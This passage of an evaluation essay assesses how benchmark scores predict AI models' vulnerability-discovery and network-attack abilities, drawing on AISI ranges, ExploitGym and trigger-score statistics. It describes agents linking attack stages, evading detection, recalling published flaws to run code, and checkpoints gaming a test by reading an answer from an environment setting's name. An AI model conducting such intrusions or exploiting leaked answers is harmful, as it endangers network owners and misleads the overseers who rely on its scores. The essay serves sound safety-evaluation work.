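Discovery may have jumped, but an observer could not tell even with the exploit scores, which is a serious problem for anyone who wanted to use those scores to find out.

A more direct check is to compare pairs of models that have results on both kinds of test. OpenAI uses SEC-bench Pro to measure vulnerability discovery in two JavaScript engines. The benchmark requires an input that triggers one of 183 known flaws.

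| Models | Exploit development: ExploitGym | Closer to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 | 54 and 15 exploits | CyberGym-E2E, crashes with a $10 limit: 67.9% and 39.7% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.5 | 39.5% and 25.95% | SEC-bench Pro: 69.8% and 63.1% |
| Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.4% and 30.3% | SEC-bench Pro: 85.4% and 79.1% |

The model that is better at exploitation is also better at discovery in all three pairs, but the size of the gap doesn't carry over. GPT-5.4 built 3.6 times as many exploits as Opus 4.6, yet Opus 4.6 nearly caught up with its crash rate once it had no spending limit. For GPT-5.5-Cyber, the odds of success were 86% higher than GPT-5.5's on ExploitGym and only 35% higher on SEC-bench Pro. Astra's odds were 69% and 55% higher than Sol's, which is a much closer match than the raw percentages suggest. (OpenAI also found that SEC-bench Pro's public grader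 made mistakes that limited the achievable score, and had to improve it.)

ExploitGym also measures discovery, though by accident. Agents sometimes retrieved the secret through a flaw other than the one they had been assigned, usually a nearby one they found along the way. In a few cases, an agent abandoned the assigned flaw as hopeless and searched for another.

| Model | Exploits using the assigned flaw | Exploits using another flaw |
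|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 6 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | 2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 7 |

The rank correlation between the columns is 0.82, though with seven models the true figure could be far lower. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview swap places, as do Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The second column is a rough measure, because an agent may remember a published flaw in old software, and an agent that succeeds with the assigned flaw has no reason to look further. Success in both columns requires exploitation, which probably makes them agree more than discovery and exploitation do.

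An exploit score can therefore help an evaluator guess which of two models finds more flaws, but not how much discovery has improved. The score can also rise too late to serve as an early warning, as it did with Opus 4.6.

A fairer test would ask older models to find the flaws that Mythos Preview found, without telling them where to look. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've done some things*, tries this with nine flaws that Anthropic credits to Mythos, all believed to postdate the tested models' training data. It first checks that Opus 4.7 can identify each flaw when pointed at it. This check removes faulty tasks, but it could also remove flaws that only a stronger model can understand, which are the ones most likely to show an advance. Nine flaws are also too few to distinguish models unless their abilities differ greatly.

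### Exploits as a check on false reports

A good argument for keeping exploit scores in the set anyway is that an agent can use an exploit to check its own finding. Curl's maintainers and Cloudflare both remarked on how few false reports Mythos Preview produced.

Suppose a scan turns up 100 suspected logic flaws, 20 of them real, and a reviewer needs an hour for each. An agent that can exploit 12 of the 20 delivers 12 proven flaws that need very little review. An agent that can exploit 2 leaves the reviewer with 98 hours of reading. If review time is the bottleneck, the first agent is far more useful, although both suspected exactly the same flaws. (If the reviewer reads only the proven reports, however, the first agent's other 8 real flaws go unrepaired.)

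The argument is weaker for memory errors, because a sanitizer can confirm them from a crash. The agent only needs to trigger the flaw, which is near the bottom of ExploitBench's ladder, and going further adds nothing to the proof. Opus 4.6's Firefox reports were all valid with almost no exploits to back them, and Mythos Preview still made mistakes on curl. Exploit skill probably belongs in a surrogate for proven findings per hour of review, especially for logic flaws, but not in one for the number of flaws an agent can find.

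### Saturation and faulty tasks

CyberGym shows how a benchmark can saturate below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as a full score, and it suspects the real maximum is lower. The instructions also don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. According to Anthropic, frontier models cause some crash in at least 95% of tasks when any flaw counts. A model that scores 83% may therefore be finding a different flaw in roughly another 12% of tasks. CyberGym counts those runs as failures, but a measure of discovery should count them as successes.

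Adding more tasks would not help, because with 1,507 of them, chance moves a score near 83% by only about one percentage point. GPT-5.5-Cyber's 3.8-point lead over GPT-5.5 is therefore probably real, but it may reflect only a better guess at what a vague description means. On ExploitGym, where scores are well below the maximum, the same two models are 13.6 points apart. Some of that gap could exist because a model adapted for security work may refuse less often.

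Digital Watch reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 nearly tied on the UK institute's expert tasks. On ExploitBench, however, Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws to run its own code, while GPT-5.5 did so with one, and only in OpenAI's own harness.

ExploitBench saturated about four months after its paper appeared in May 2026. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. Remembering published flaws may have helped Astra. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one, and used that to run its own code.

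OpenAI responded by building a new version from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, or 11.5% when Sol hit its turn limit less often. The new version also gives credit only for code execution, covers official Chrome releases as well as V8, and may include flaws that don't allow code execution, so Astra's fall from 100% to 39% doesn't measure contamination. The comparison between the models is more informative. Astra led Sol by 100% to 78.5% on the old version and by more than three to one on the new. Astra also used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test, which is direct evidence of discovery that its exploit score doesn't reflect.

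Developers of security agents had noticed the problem earlier. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that the security company Armadin had dismissed the public benchmarks as "useless" by late 2025, after its agents beat all of them within four weeks. Armadin sells automated attacks, so it has a reason to say this, but the scores on Cybench and CyberGym support its claim.

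### Two checkpoints of one model

The early version of Mythos Preview that confused comparisons with GPT-5.5 was a checkpoint, a snapshot saved during development. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing received a later version on 7 April. Epoch AI found the early version very close to GPT-5.5 in security ability and the April version much stronger. The people who saw little difference between the two companies' models were therefore right about the early version, which Anthropic's partners weren't using.

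The difference was large enough to change whether a model could do a task at all. When the UK institute published its results for GPT-5.5, no model had completed the institute's simulated industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

Fitting a relation between a surrogate and real discoveries requires a score and a discovery count from the same checkpoint. Mythos Preview's published score on the index's one defensive benchmark comes from the early version, while Glasswing's partners found their vulnerabilities with the April version. Pairing those results would overstate how many discoveries go with a modest surrogate score.

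Changing the set-up can distort such a relation just as badly. GPT-5.5 exploited 13.4% of ExploitGym's flaws in the original paper and 25.95% in results OpenAI published a few weeks later.

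## What surrogates miss about real attacks

Even a benchmark that perfectly predicted vulnerability discovery would leave out most of an attack. An attacker who has found a serious flaw and has a working exploit must still do all the operational work, from choosing a victim to reaching a goal unnoticed.

An evaluator who only wants to know how many flaws a model can find can ignore this component. But people also use discovery scores to judge how dangerous a model is, and for that purpose the component matters a great deal. Carrying out whole attacks is one of the two ways a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level.

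### What an attacker has to do besides finding a flaw

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report from the US consulting firm Booz Allen, divides an attack on a company network into seven stages. The attacker gathers information about the target, gets in, sets up lasting access, obtains credentials such as passwords, gains higher privileges, moves to other machines and reaches the objective, typically control of the whole network. A newly discovered flaw may help the attacker get in or gain privileges, but a stolen password can sometimes do the same.

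Choosing a victim comes before all these stages, and avoiding detection matters throughout. Attackers may also have to deceive people. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a private set of multi-stage attack scenarios, covers more of this than most tests. Its simulated networks contain monitoring tools that respond to the agent's actions and simulated employees, some easier to fool than others. Irregular acknowledges that a simulation can't fully reproduce the defences and people of a real organization.

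Irregular says that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. It concludes that single-task tests underestimate operational risk. These failures seem to support the opposite conclusion, since a test that misses them makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

| Surrogate family | Operational skills it exercises | What it leaves untested |
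|---|---|---|
| Code prediction, function labelling, security quizzes | At most, knowledge of how attacks proceed | Everything an attacker does |
| Mathematics and science problems | Some planning | Everything an attacker does |
| Long coding and command-line tasks | Persistence and recovery from mistakes | Anything involving a victim, a network or a defender |
| Capture-the-flag tasks, exploit benchmarks | Getting into one program or machine | Choosing a victim, moving through a network, avoiding detection |
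| AISI's ranges up to July 2026 | Obtaining credentials, moving between machines, reaching a set goal | Choosing a victim, deceiving people, avoiding detection |
| CyScenarioBench | The same, plus dealing with simulated employees and monitoring | Choosing a victim, real people and real defenders |

Evaluators have known for some time that their benchmarks don't adequately test whether an attack would be detected. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) wrote that the institute was moving from capture-the-flag tasks to ranges partly because the tasks represented defensive monitoring poorly. Yet in July 2026, AISI's ranges still had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts.

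Zheng and Zhu (2026) offer one remedy in *ZERO-APT*, where a second language model reads the target's activity logs and tries to detect the attack as it happens. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, also call for tests with active defenders, but warn that these cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Evaluators would therefore have to use the same defender for every model they compare.

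### Why failure costs more in an attack

A failed search on one's own copy of a program costs only computing. A failed attempt on someone else's network may alert them. If each attempt carries a 5% chance of detection, the chance that 20 attempts all go unnoticed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Repeated attempts are therefore worth much less. Suppose an agent keeps trying until it succeeds or someone detects it. If each attempt has a chance d of detection and an undetected attempt has a chance p of success, the agent eventually succeeds with probability

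p(1 − d) / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

| Chance of success per undetected attempt | 500 attempts on one's own copy | Unlimited attempts, each with a 5% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 16% |
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 49% |
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 79% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 90% |

Someone searching their own copy can make up for a 1% success rate by paying for more runs, but an attacker can't, so a model with a 20% success rate is much more likely to get what the attacker wants.

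A pass@k score with a large k, which is often realistic for discovery, can therefore greatly overstate how well a model would attack a live network. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of CyScenarioBench's 10 scenarios, but its average success rate was 59%, which is the better guide to an attack that allows only one try.

The 5% is only an illustration, and detection doesn't always end an attack, because a security team may ignore the alert. Failure matters most when the attacker wants one particular, well-defended target. It matters less to criminals who don't care whom they rob, because they can move on to others. With a 16% chance against each victim, an attacker who tries ten similar victims has about an 82% chance of getting into at least one.

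Skill at discovery can also reduce the number of risky attempts. An attacker who has a copy of the victim's software can find a flaw and test the exploit in private, then use it on the live network only once.

### Short tasks and a 32-step attack

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, shows how much results on short tasks can differ from results on a full simulated attack. AISI tested two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 70 tasks from its narrow suite and on several cyber ranges. One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

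| Open-weight model | Result on narrow tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

DeepSeek V4-Pro's result is the more striking because Sonnet 4.5 was not among the leading models for security. The narrow tasks would have led an evaluator to expect DeepSeek V4-Pro to beat it. AISI summarizes the overall gap as 4 to 7 months, but on this range DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind.

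The growth in GLM-5.2's lag is weaker evidence. AISI measures the lag by finding an earlier model with similar results, so the lag can only jump from one release date to another. GLM-5.2 dropped from the level of Opus 4.6 to that of Opus 4.5, and Anthropic released those models only three months apart. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 using slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11, so a shorter range would have shown no difference between them.

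The token budget probably doesn't explain the disagreement. AISI allowed far more tokens on the range than on the narrow tasks, which could have favoured different models. But the open models still matched the same closed ones when AISI ran all 96 narrow tasks with 50 million tokens each.

The length of the attack could explain part of it. A model that completes each step 98% of the time will look nearly identical on short tasks to one that completes each step 95% of the time. Over 32 steps, the first finishes 52% of the time and the second 19%. That small difference could account for GLM-5.2's lag even if attacks require no separate operational skill. It doesn't explain DeepSeek V4-Pro's result so easily, because a longer task should increase a model's lead rather than reverse it.

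AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has only a few ranges, though it says its other ranges gave broadly similar results. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for a particular step or because it can't keep planning and acting coherently for long enough.

A full run on the range cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Opus 4.5, so the price of one Opus run covers 71 DeepSeek runs. In a simulation, someone could keep trying without risking detection. On a live network, even if each run had only a 5% chance of being detected, the chance of all 71 going unnoticed would be less than 3%.

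### Missing skill or missing endurance?

AISI could separate the two explanations by starting a fresh agent at the step where the model stalled, with all the access and information the first run had collected. If the fresh agent usually got past that step, the first one probably lacked endurance. If it failed too, the model probably lacked the skill.

Other research suggests that endurance is at least part of the problem. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that automatically links single-vulnerability environments into larger networks, where the agent has to use each compromised machine to reach the next. Agents were much better at early compromises than at sustaining an attack across several machines, which makes it less likely that AISI's result comes from a few unusual ranges. However, the benchmark's 1,148 ranges are variations on 287 attack chains, so they provide less independent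 evidence than their number suggests.

*Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares two generations of PentestGPT, a system for AI-assisted penetration testing, on the same three targets. The older version completed roughly half the subtasks on machines it never solved. A benchmark that gives credit for each subtask would therefore give it about half the score of a system that completes the attack, although an attacker would gain nothing from the unfinished attacks. In the original PentestGPT evaluation, the most common reason for failure was losing track of earlier events in the session.

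*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) notes similar difficulties in software engineering and web navigation, and suggests that the barriers aren't specific to penetration testing. If so, long non-security tasks may be useful surrogates for this part of an attack.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, tried to find where agents break down by varying the setting:

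- 17 tasks have one known flaw on one machine. Between 30% and 86% of human practitioners had solved each of them.
- 7 tasks have several machines, most of them mixing vulnerable machines with sound ones, and the agent isn't told how many flaws there are.
- 5 tasks require the agent to use one compromised machine to reach another.
- 3 tasks put a firewall in front of a vulnerable web application.

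Seven models from 2025 had up to five tries at each task. They solved some of the single-machine tasks, did much worse on the network tasks, and never got past a firewall. The models are now far out of date, but the design is still useful because it shows which complication makes models fail.

The firewall tasks are less informative about avoiding detection than they seem. The firewalls had no publicly known weaknesses, so the agent had to discover a new way around them, which is closer to vulnerability discovery than to stealth. An agent could also fail four times without consequences before succeeding.

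### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is much harder than The Last Ones, which AISI describes as a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and software that guards individual machines against attack. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) states that nobody planted a route into the network, so the agents had to find one.

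The agents started with a connection to the network but no passwords for it. AISI told them only the objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI spent five months building the range, and its chief executive had expected it to last much longer.

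In Zero Energy, agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. Much of it resembles a search for unknown flaws, so Zero Energy tests research ability as well as the ability to operate in a network. The result can't show how much each ability improved.

The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones, a range with planted flaws. Sol still failed on a hardened range, so its success on the first didn't predict success on the second.

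The gap between Sol and Astra on Zero Energy was also much wider than on CyScenarioBench, where Sol averaged 27% and Astra 59%. One explanation is that Zero Energy is a single range, so a model may succeed almost every time if it can devise the necessary technique and fail every time if it can't. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below 78%, but they don't show how many other networks it could break into.

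AISI lists several limitations that made the test easier than a real attack. No security team, human or AI, was watching the network or responding. AISI also had to turn off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a security team plenty of time to notice the attack.

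The agents also had an advantage that AISI hadn't intended, because a mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. In effect, they started inside the network, so the result is poor evidence that they could have got in from outside.

Other limits could make the results overstate or understate how well the models would do in a real attack. The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, with no real users, cloud identity services or forgotten old systems. These things make a real network more confusing, but some would also give an attacker more ways in. AISI notes that a better harness, a larger budget or human help could have improved the models' results. It had also switched off the models' safeguards, which is reasonable when measuring what a model can do but means the results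 don't describe the public versions.

### Is operation still a separate bottleneck?

Irregular's results for Astra and Sol support the view that it is. Astra scored higher on vulnerability research and exploitation, but the two models were almost level on evasion, at 52% and 51%. Astra also had no success against fully hardened targets. The suite has only 22 challenges across three areas, however, so the evasion scores rest on few tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones also supports that view.

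The opposing view is that models are overcoming the bottleneck as they get better at long, difficult work in general. Astra's average on CyScenarioBench was more than double Sol's, and both Astra models solved Zero Energy. Earlier in the year, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks but only "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag tasks.

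Outside simulations, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI agents can sometimes complete a real intrusion. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means. AISI also had models search a staging copy of its research platform for configuration mistakes, and they found several real ones. However, the models had no reason to hide, because AISI had invited the search.

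Each view seems right about a different part of operation. Models are clearly getting better at linking many steps into an attack, and this skill probably improves with their performance on other long tasks. There is much less evidence that they are getting better at avoiding detection. The only direct comparison here shows almost no change, and most other tests don't penalize an agent for being noticed. Evaluators could use long, non-security tasks as a surrogate for linking steps, but they have no established surrogate for avoiding detection.

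Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index scores finding vulnerabilities and carrying out attacks separately, so it could help show how closely the two abilities are related. Its Vulnerability Research Score measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled programs without seeing the source code (Sanabria, 2026, *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*). The easier version of the test uses a small amount of code with planted flaws, and the harder one uses a larger program with no planted flaws. A second score measures how far the model gets through an attack on a Windows network. An evaluator could correlate the two scores across models, then adjust for release date.

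Sanabria reads the updated results as showing that Mythos and GPT-6 Astra reliably took control of the network and that three other models, including GLM-5.2, did so occasionally. He assumes that nobody was defending the network, and notes that Booz Allen doesn't give the cost of the attacks.

The harness also matters a great deal. Claude Sonnet 5 placed 15th of 18 models on the index, but The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes how adding attack software undercut the ranking. Booz Allen warns that testing models in isolation understates the risk. A harness can help a model with poor endurance by keeping records, suggesting next steps and stopping it from repeating itself. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so DeepSeek V4-Pro might have got further with a better harness.

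### Why few AI-found flaws are exploited

Attackers are known to have exploited few of the vulnerabilities that AI has helped find. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck could confirm exploitation of only 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities it attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%. Of the 126 published vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing, attackers had exploited one.

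The 1.3% rate is roughly the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities, so it is not evidence that AI tools find less useful flaws than people do. With only 14 cases, however, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. At the overall rate, one or two of Glasswing's 126 vulnerabilities would have been exploited, so its single case is also consistent with that rate.

A low rate of real-world exploitation doesn't show that a model has low ability, partly because attackers need so few flaws. If a model found 1,000 flaws and could exploit all of them, but criminals made enough money with 10, the exploitation rate would be 1%. Sanabria argues that opportunistic attackers rarely need new vulnerabilities, because flaws that are years old still work against many organizations.

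VulnCheck's list of AI-found flaws depends on public information about how people found them. Researchers who report flaws have reason to provide that information, but criminals who find flaws with AI and use them quietly do not. The list therefore mostly covers flaws that defenders had a chance to repair, and may miss the ones that attackers found first.

Exploitation also takes time. Among vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, the median delay from publication to exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026. A flaw published in June had at most a month to appear in VulnCheck's half-year figures, so the exploitation rate for recent AI-found flaws may still rise.

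VulnCheck's data suggest that faster discovery had not yet led to a matching increase in attacks. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of publication stayed at roughly 200, even as the number of published vulnerabilities grew. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind the report, concludes that frontier models are currently more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. That is a reasonable conclusion about how people were using the models, but it doesn't establish the limits of what the models can do.

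The situation can also change quickly. As of 3 November 2026, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. These statements concern different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. But *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Attackers were combining cheap models with ready-made attack software to exploit them faster and more persistently. Even an accurate test of vulnerability discovery would not have measured this ability.

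## Assembling a set of surrogates and setting a threshold

Surrogates can't show how dangerous a model would be in an attacker's hands, but they can help an evaluator decide which models need a direct test of vulnerability discovery. The evaluator needs a set of tests that together predict the target capability, and a trigger score, the surrogate result above which direct testing is required. The procedure has nine steps:

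1. State the claim that the scores should support.
2. List the skills that the claim depends on.
3. Choose tests that cover different skills and that the best models are still far from completing.
4. Run a group of reference models on both the surrogates and the criterion measure.
5. Fit the relation between the two sets of results.
6. Check the relation on models released later.
7. Set the trigger score.
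8. Directly test every model that reaches it.
9. Refit the relation on a schedule, replacing tests that have saturated.

### From a claim to a set of tests

The claim "This model is not dangerously good at finding flaws" is too vague to test. CSIS recommends specifying the harmful outcome, who would cause it, what that person or group already has, which obstacle the model removes and what people would still have to do. A usable claim might be "Given the source code of ten widely used C programs, a standard harness and $10,000 of computing, the model will find fewer than five high-severity flaws without human help." This claim also defines the criterion measure, but it doesn't cover a government that could spend $10 million.

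The skills are those needed for the seven steps of a search, from picking where to look to deciding when to give up. As of December 2026, a reasonable starting set would be:

| Test | Steps it mainly covers | Best published score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLoc Bench, with its repaired projects | Picking where to look, avoiding false alarms | F1 of 0.229 for locating flaws | The agent can't run the software |
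| SWE-Test's branch task | Tracing data, constructing an input | 55% | The agent doesn't have to suspect a flaw |
| Long command-line tasks | Confirming by running, persistence | Varies | Success is usually easy to check |
| CWE-bench | Nearly all | 67% | The flaws are planted |

The first two scores come from models weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so an evaluator would have to check that the newest models haven't saturated those tests. None of the four tests measures severity judgement directly, but a set of past flaws with experts' severity ratings could.

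A benchmark's total score is a crude guide to how much more improvement it can measure, and results on individual tasks are a better one. Epoch AI found that publicly described biology benchmarks had all saturated rapidly. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND, 2026) then looked at individual tasks and found that many no longer provided information, but that some difficult ones still separated models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks.

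Their method, item response theory, estimates how hard each task is and how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. In a common version, a model of ability θ solves a task with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the task's difficulty and a its sharpness. The information that the task provides about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when the model has an even chance of solving it. Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally sharp tasks, and a frontier model has a 97% chance of solving each of 80 of them and a 50% chance on the other 20. Those 20 tasks provide about 68% of the information, so an evaluator could drop the rest and spend the money on more attempts at the hard ones.

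To apply the method to vulnerability discovery, an evaluator would collect each reference model's result on every task and drop the tasks that every model passes. Tasks that no model has solved should stay if an expert has confirmed they are solvable, because the next generation may solve them. The evaluator would then label each task with the step of the search it tests. If a new model's gains all come from tasks that require constructing an input, it may have overcome the step that held back earlier models, which wouldn't be visible in a total score.

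A task can also separate models for the wrong reason, such as a strict answer format, so the evaluator still has to compare the selected tasks with the criterion.

### Fitting the relation and checking it on later models

About two dozen reference models would be a sensible minimum. They should come from several companies and cover a wide range of ability, with one version of each. Each model needs the same checkpoint, harness and budget on the surrogates as on the criterion. The direct tests will be by far the largest expense.

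Take the earlier invented example, in which a coding test and a security test together explain 74% of the variance in discovery. With all scores standardized, the best prediction is

predicted discovery = 0.40 × coding score + 0.55 × security score

A model 0.8 standard deviations above average on coding and 0.2 below average on security has a predicted discovery score of 0.21. With only two dozen reference models, an evaluator can't reliably estimate weights for more than two or three tests. If there are more tests, it is better to average similar ones first.

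A relation nearly always fits the models used to estimate it better than it fits new ones. Adding a useless test never lowers the share of variance explained in the original models, and usually raises it slightly. The evaluator should therefore fit the relation to models released before some date and use it to predict the results of later ones, as Pimpale and colleagues did with general benchmarks.

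The evaluator can then count how many later models beat their prediction by more than the allowed margin. If the margin should be exceeded 5% of the time and three out of ten later models exceed it, the relation is probably wrong, since that would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. If none of the ten exceeds it, that is only weak evidence that the relation holds, since there would be an 11% chance of seeing none even if the true rate were 20%.

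### Working out the trigger score

Suppose the danger line is one standard deviation above the reference models' mean on the criterion, and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance that a model just below the trigger is above the danger line.

If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, 5% of models will beat their prediction by more than 1.645 times the standard deviation of the errors. That standard deviation is the square root of the unexplained share of the variance, so

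trigger = danger line − 1.645 × √(1 − share explained)

The two-test set explains 74.4% before rounding, which leaves errors with a standard deviation of 0.506:

1 − 1.645 × 0.506 = +0.17

The coding test alone explains 58%, which leaves errors of 0.650:

1 − 1.645 × 0.650 = −0.07

Both triggers are predicted discovery scores, not raw test scores. The model in the example, with a prediction of 0.21, would need a direct test under either trigger. If future models resemble the reference models, the two options compare as follows:

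| | Two-test set | Coding test alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, in standard deviations from the mean | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| Models that need a direct test | 42% | 54% |
| Cleared models that are above the danger line | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Models above the danger line that the evaluator misses | 3% | 4% |

The third row is well below 5% because most cleared models are far below the trigger. The second test is useful mainly because it avoids direct tests. It saves money if running it on a model costs less than about a tenth as much as a direct test.

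A stricter standard requires many more direct tests. If the evaluator accepts only a 1% chance, the trigger for the set falls to −0.18 and 58% of models need direct tests, while the trigger for the coding test falls to −0.51 and 75% need them.

These figures also assume that the evaluator knows the relation exactly. With only ten reference models and the same estimated error, allowing for uncertainty in the fit would lower the set's trigger from +0.17 to about −0.01.

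### Why new frontier models weaken the calculation

The calculation assumes that a new model's errors are centred on zero and as widely spread as the reference models' errors. This assumption is least certain for a new frontier model, which may score higher than every reference model and have been trained differently.

If its predicted score is far above the trigger, this doesn't matter, because it will get a direct test anyway. The problem arises when the model falls just below. If models of its generation discover more than the old relation predicts by half a standard deviation, the chance that it is above the danger line is 26%, not 5%. If their errors are centred on zero but twice as widely spread, the chance is 21%. (The exact shape of the distribution matters less at 5% than at 1%, where a few extreme cases can make a big difference.)

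The problem is even worse if the danger threshold lies above every reference model, as it would for an ability that no model has yet shown, because the evaluator would have to extend the fitted line beyond the data. If every reference model had failed AISI's Zero Energy range, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, no line fitted to their results could have predicted GPT-6 Astra's success there.

A simple safeguard is to directly test any model that sets a new record on any surrogate, whatever its predicted score.

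### When to average scores, require all of them or act on any one

Averaging scores works well for tests of the same skill, because their errors partly cancel out, but poorly for tests of different steps, because a good average can hide a weakness at one step that would make the whole attempt fail.

It makes sense to require high scores on all the tests when each one measures a necessary skill and the evaluator wants to conclude that a model has the target capability. If the evaluator only wants an early warning, any one high score is a sensible trigger, because a false alarm leads only to running a direct test.

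Suppose each of three tests flags 90% of models that have the capability and 20% of those that don't, and the tests make their mistakes independently:

| Direct test required if | Capable models flagged | Other models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any test flags the model | 99.9% | 49% |
| At least two do | 97% | 10% |
| All three do | 73% | 1% |

A rule that requires a model to pass all three tests would miss more than a quarter of the capable models. Real tests tend to misclassify the same models, so the rules would differ less in practice.

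If a skill is necessary for the target capability, a model that lacks the skill can't have the capability, however well it does on other tests. An evaluator could clear a model on that basis, but only after confirming that it lacks the skill, because a poor harness or a refusal can also produce a low score.

For vulnerability discovery, I would average the tests within each step and use the fitted prediction as the main trigger for direct testing. I would also test directly when the score for any one step jumps well beyond its usual noise. This would catch a model that had just overcome its weak step but whose overall prediction had not yet risen enough to trigger testing.

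### After the trigger fires

OpenAI followed much of this sequence with Astra, moving from a preliminary warning to expert-led tests. Besides the browser test, OpenAI had Astra attack a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and built an exploit that raised its own privileges.

If the evaluator directly tests only the models that reach the trigger, they never learn about capable models that scored low, and the relation used to set the trigger can become wrong without anyone noticing. The evaluator should also directly test a random sample of the models below the trigger. Even one in ten would help, as long as the next refit gives each of those models ten times the weight.

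The refits have to be frequent because models mastered ExploitBench and Zero Energy so quickly. Refitting with each new generation of models, or whenever the best score passes about 80% of the achievable maximum, would be safer than refitting on a fixed yearly date. The old and new sets should share some tasks so that the evaluator can put scores from both on the same scale.

### Leaked test data

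Once a score affects whether a company can release a model, people have reasons to influence the score, and accidental errors in it also matter more. The most familiar cause of such errors is training data that includes the benchmark's answers.

Comparing a model's scores on older and newer tasks, the usual check for leaks, can mislead because the newer tasks may be harder. The evaluator should therefore compare the model's drop in score with that of models that couldn't have seen either set. If those models score 10 points lower on the newer tasks and the model under test scores 30 points lower, the extra 20 points suggest a leak.

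Answers can also leak through the test environment. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to pick out proteins that bind to a target, without being told how many of the five candidates were correct. Some intermediate checkpoints inferred that there was only one from the name of an environment setting, which included the phrase "single_true". Fresh tasks wouldn't have prevented this, so someone has to read the records of successful runs to catch such leaks.

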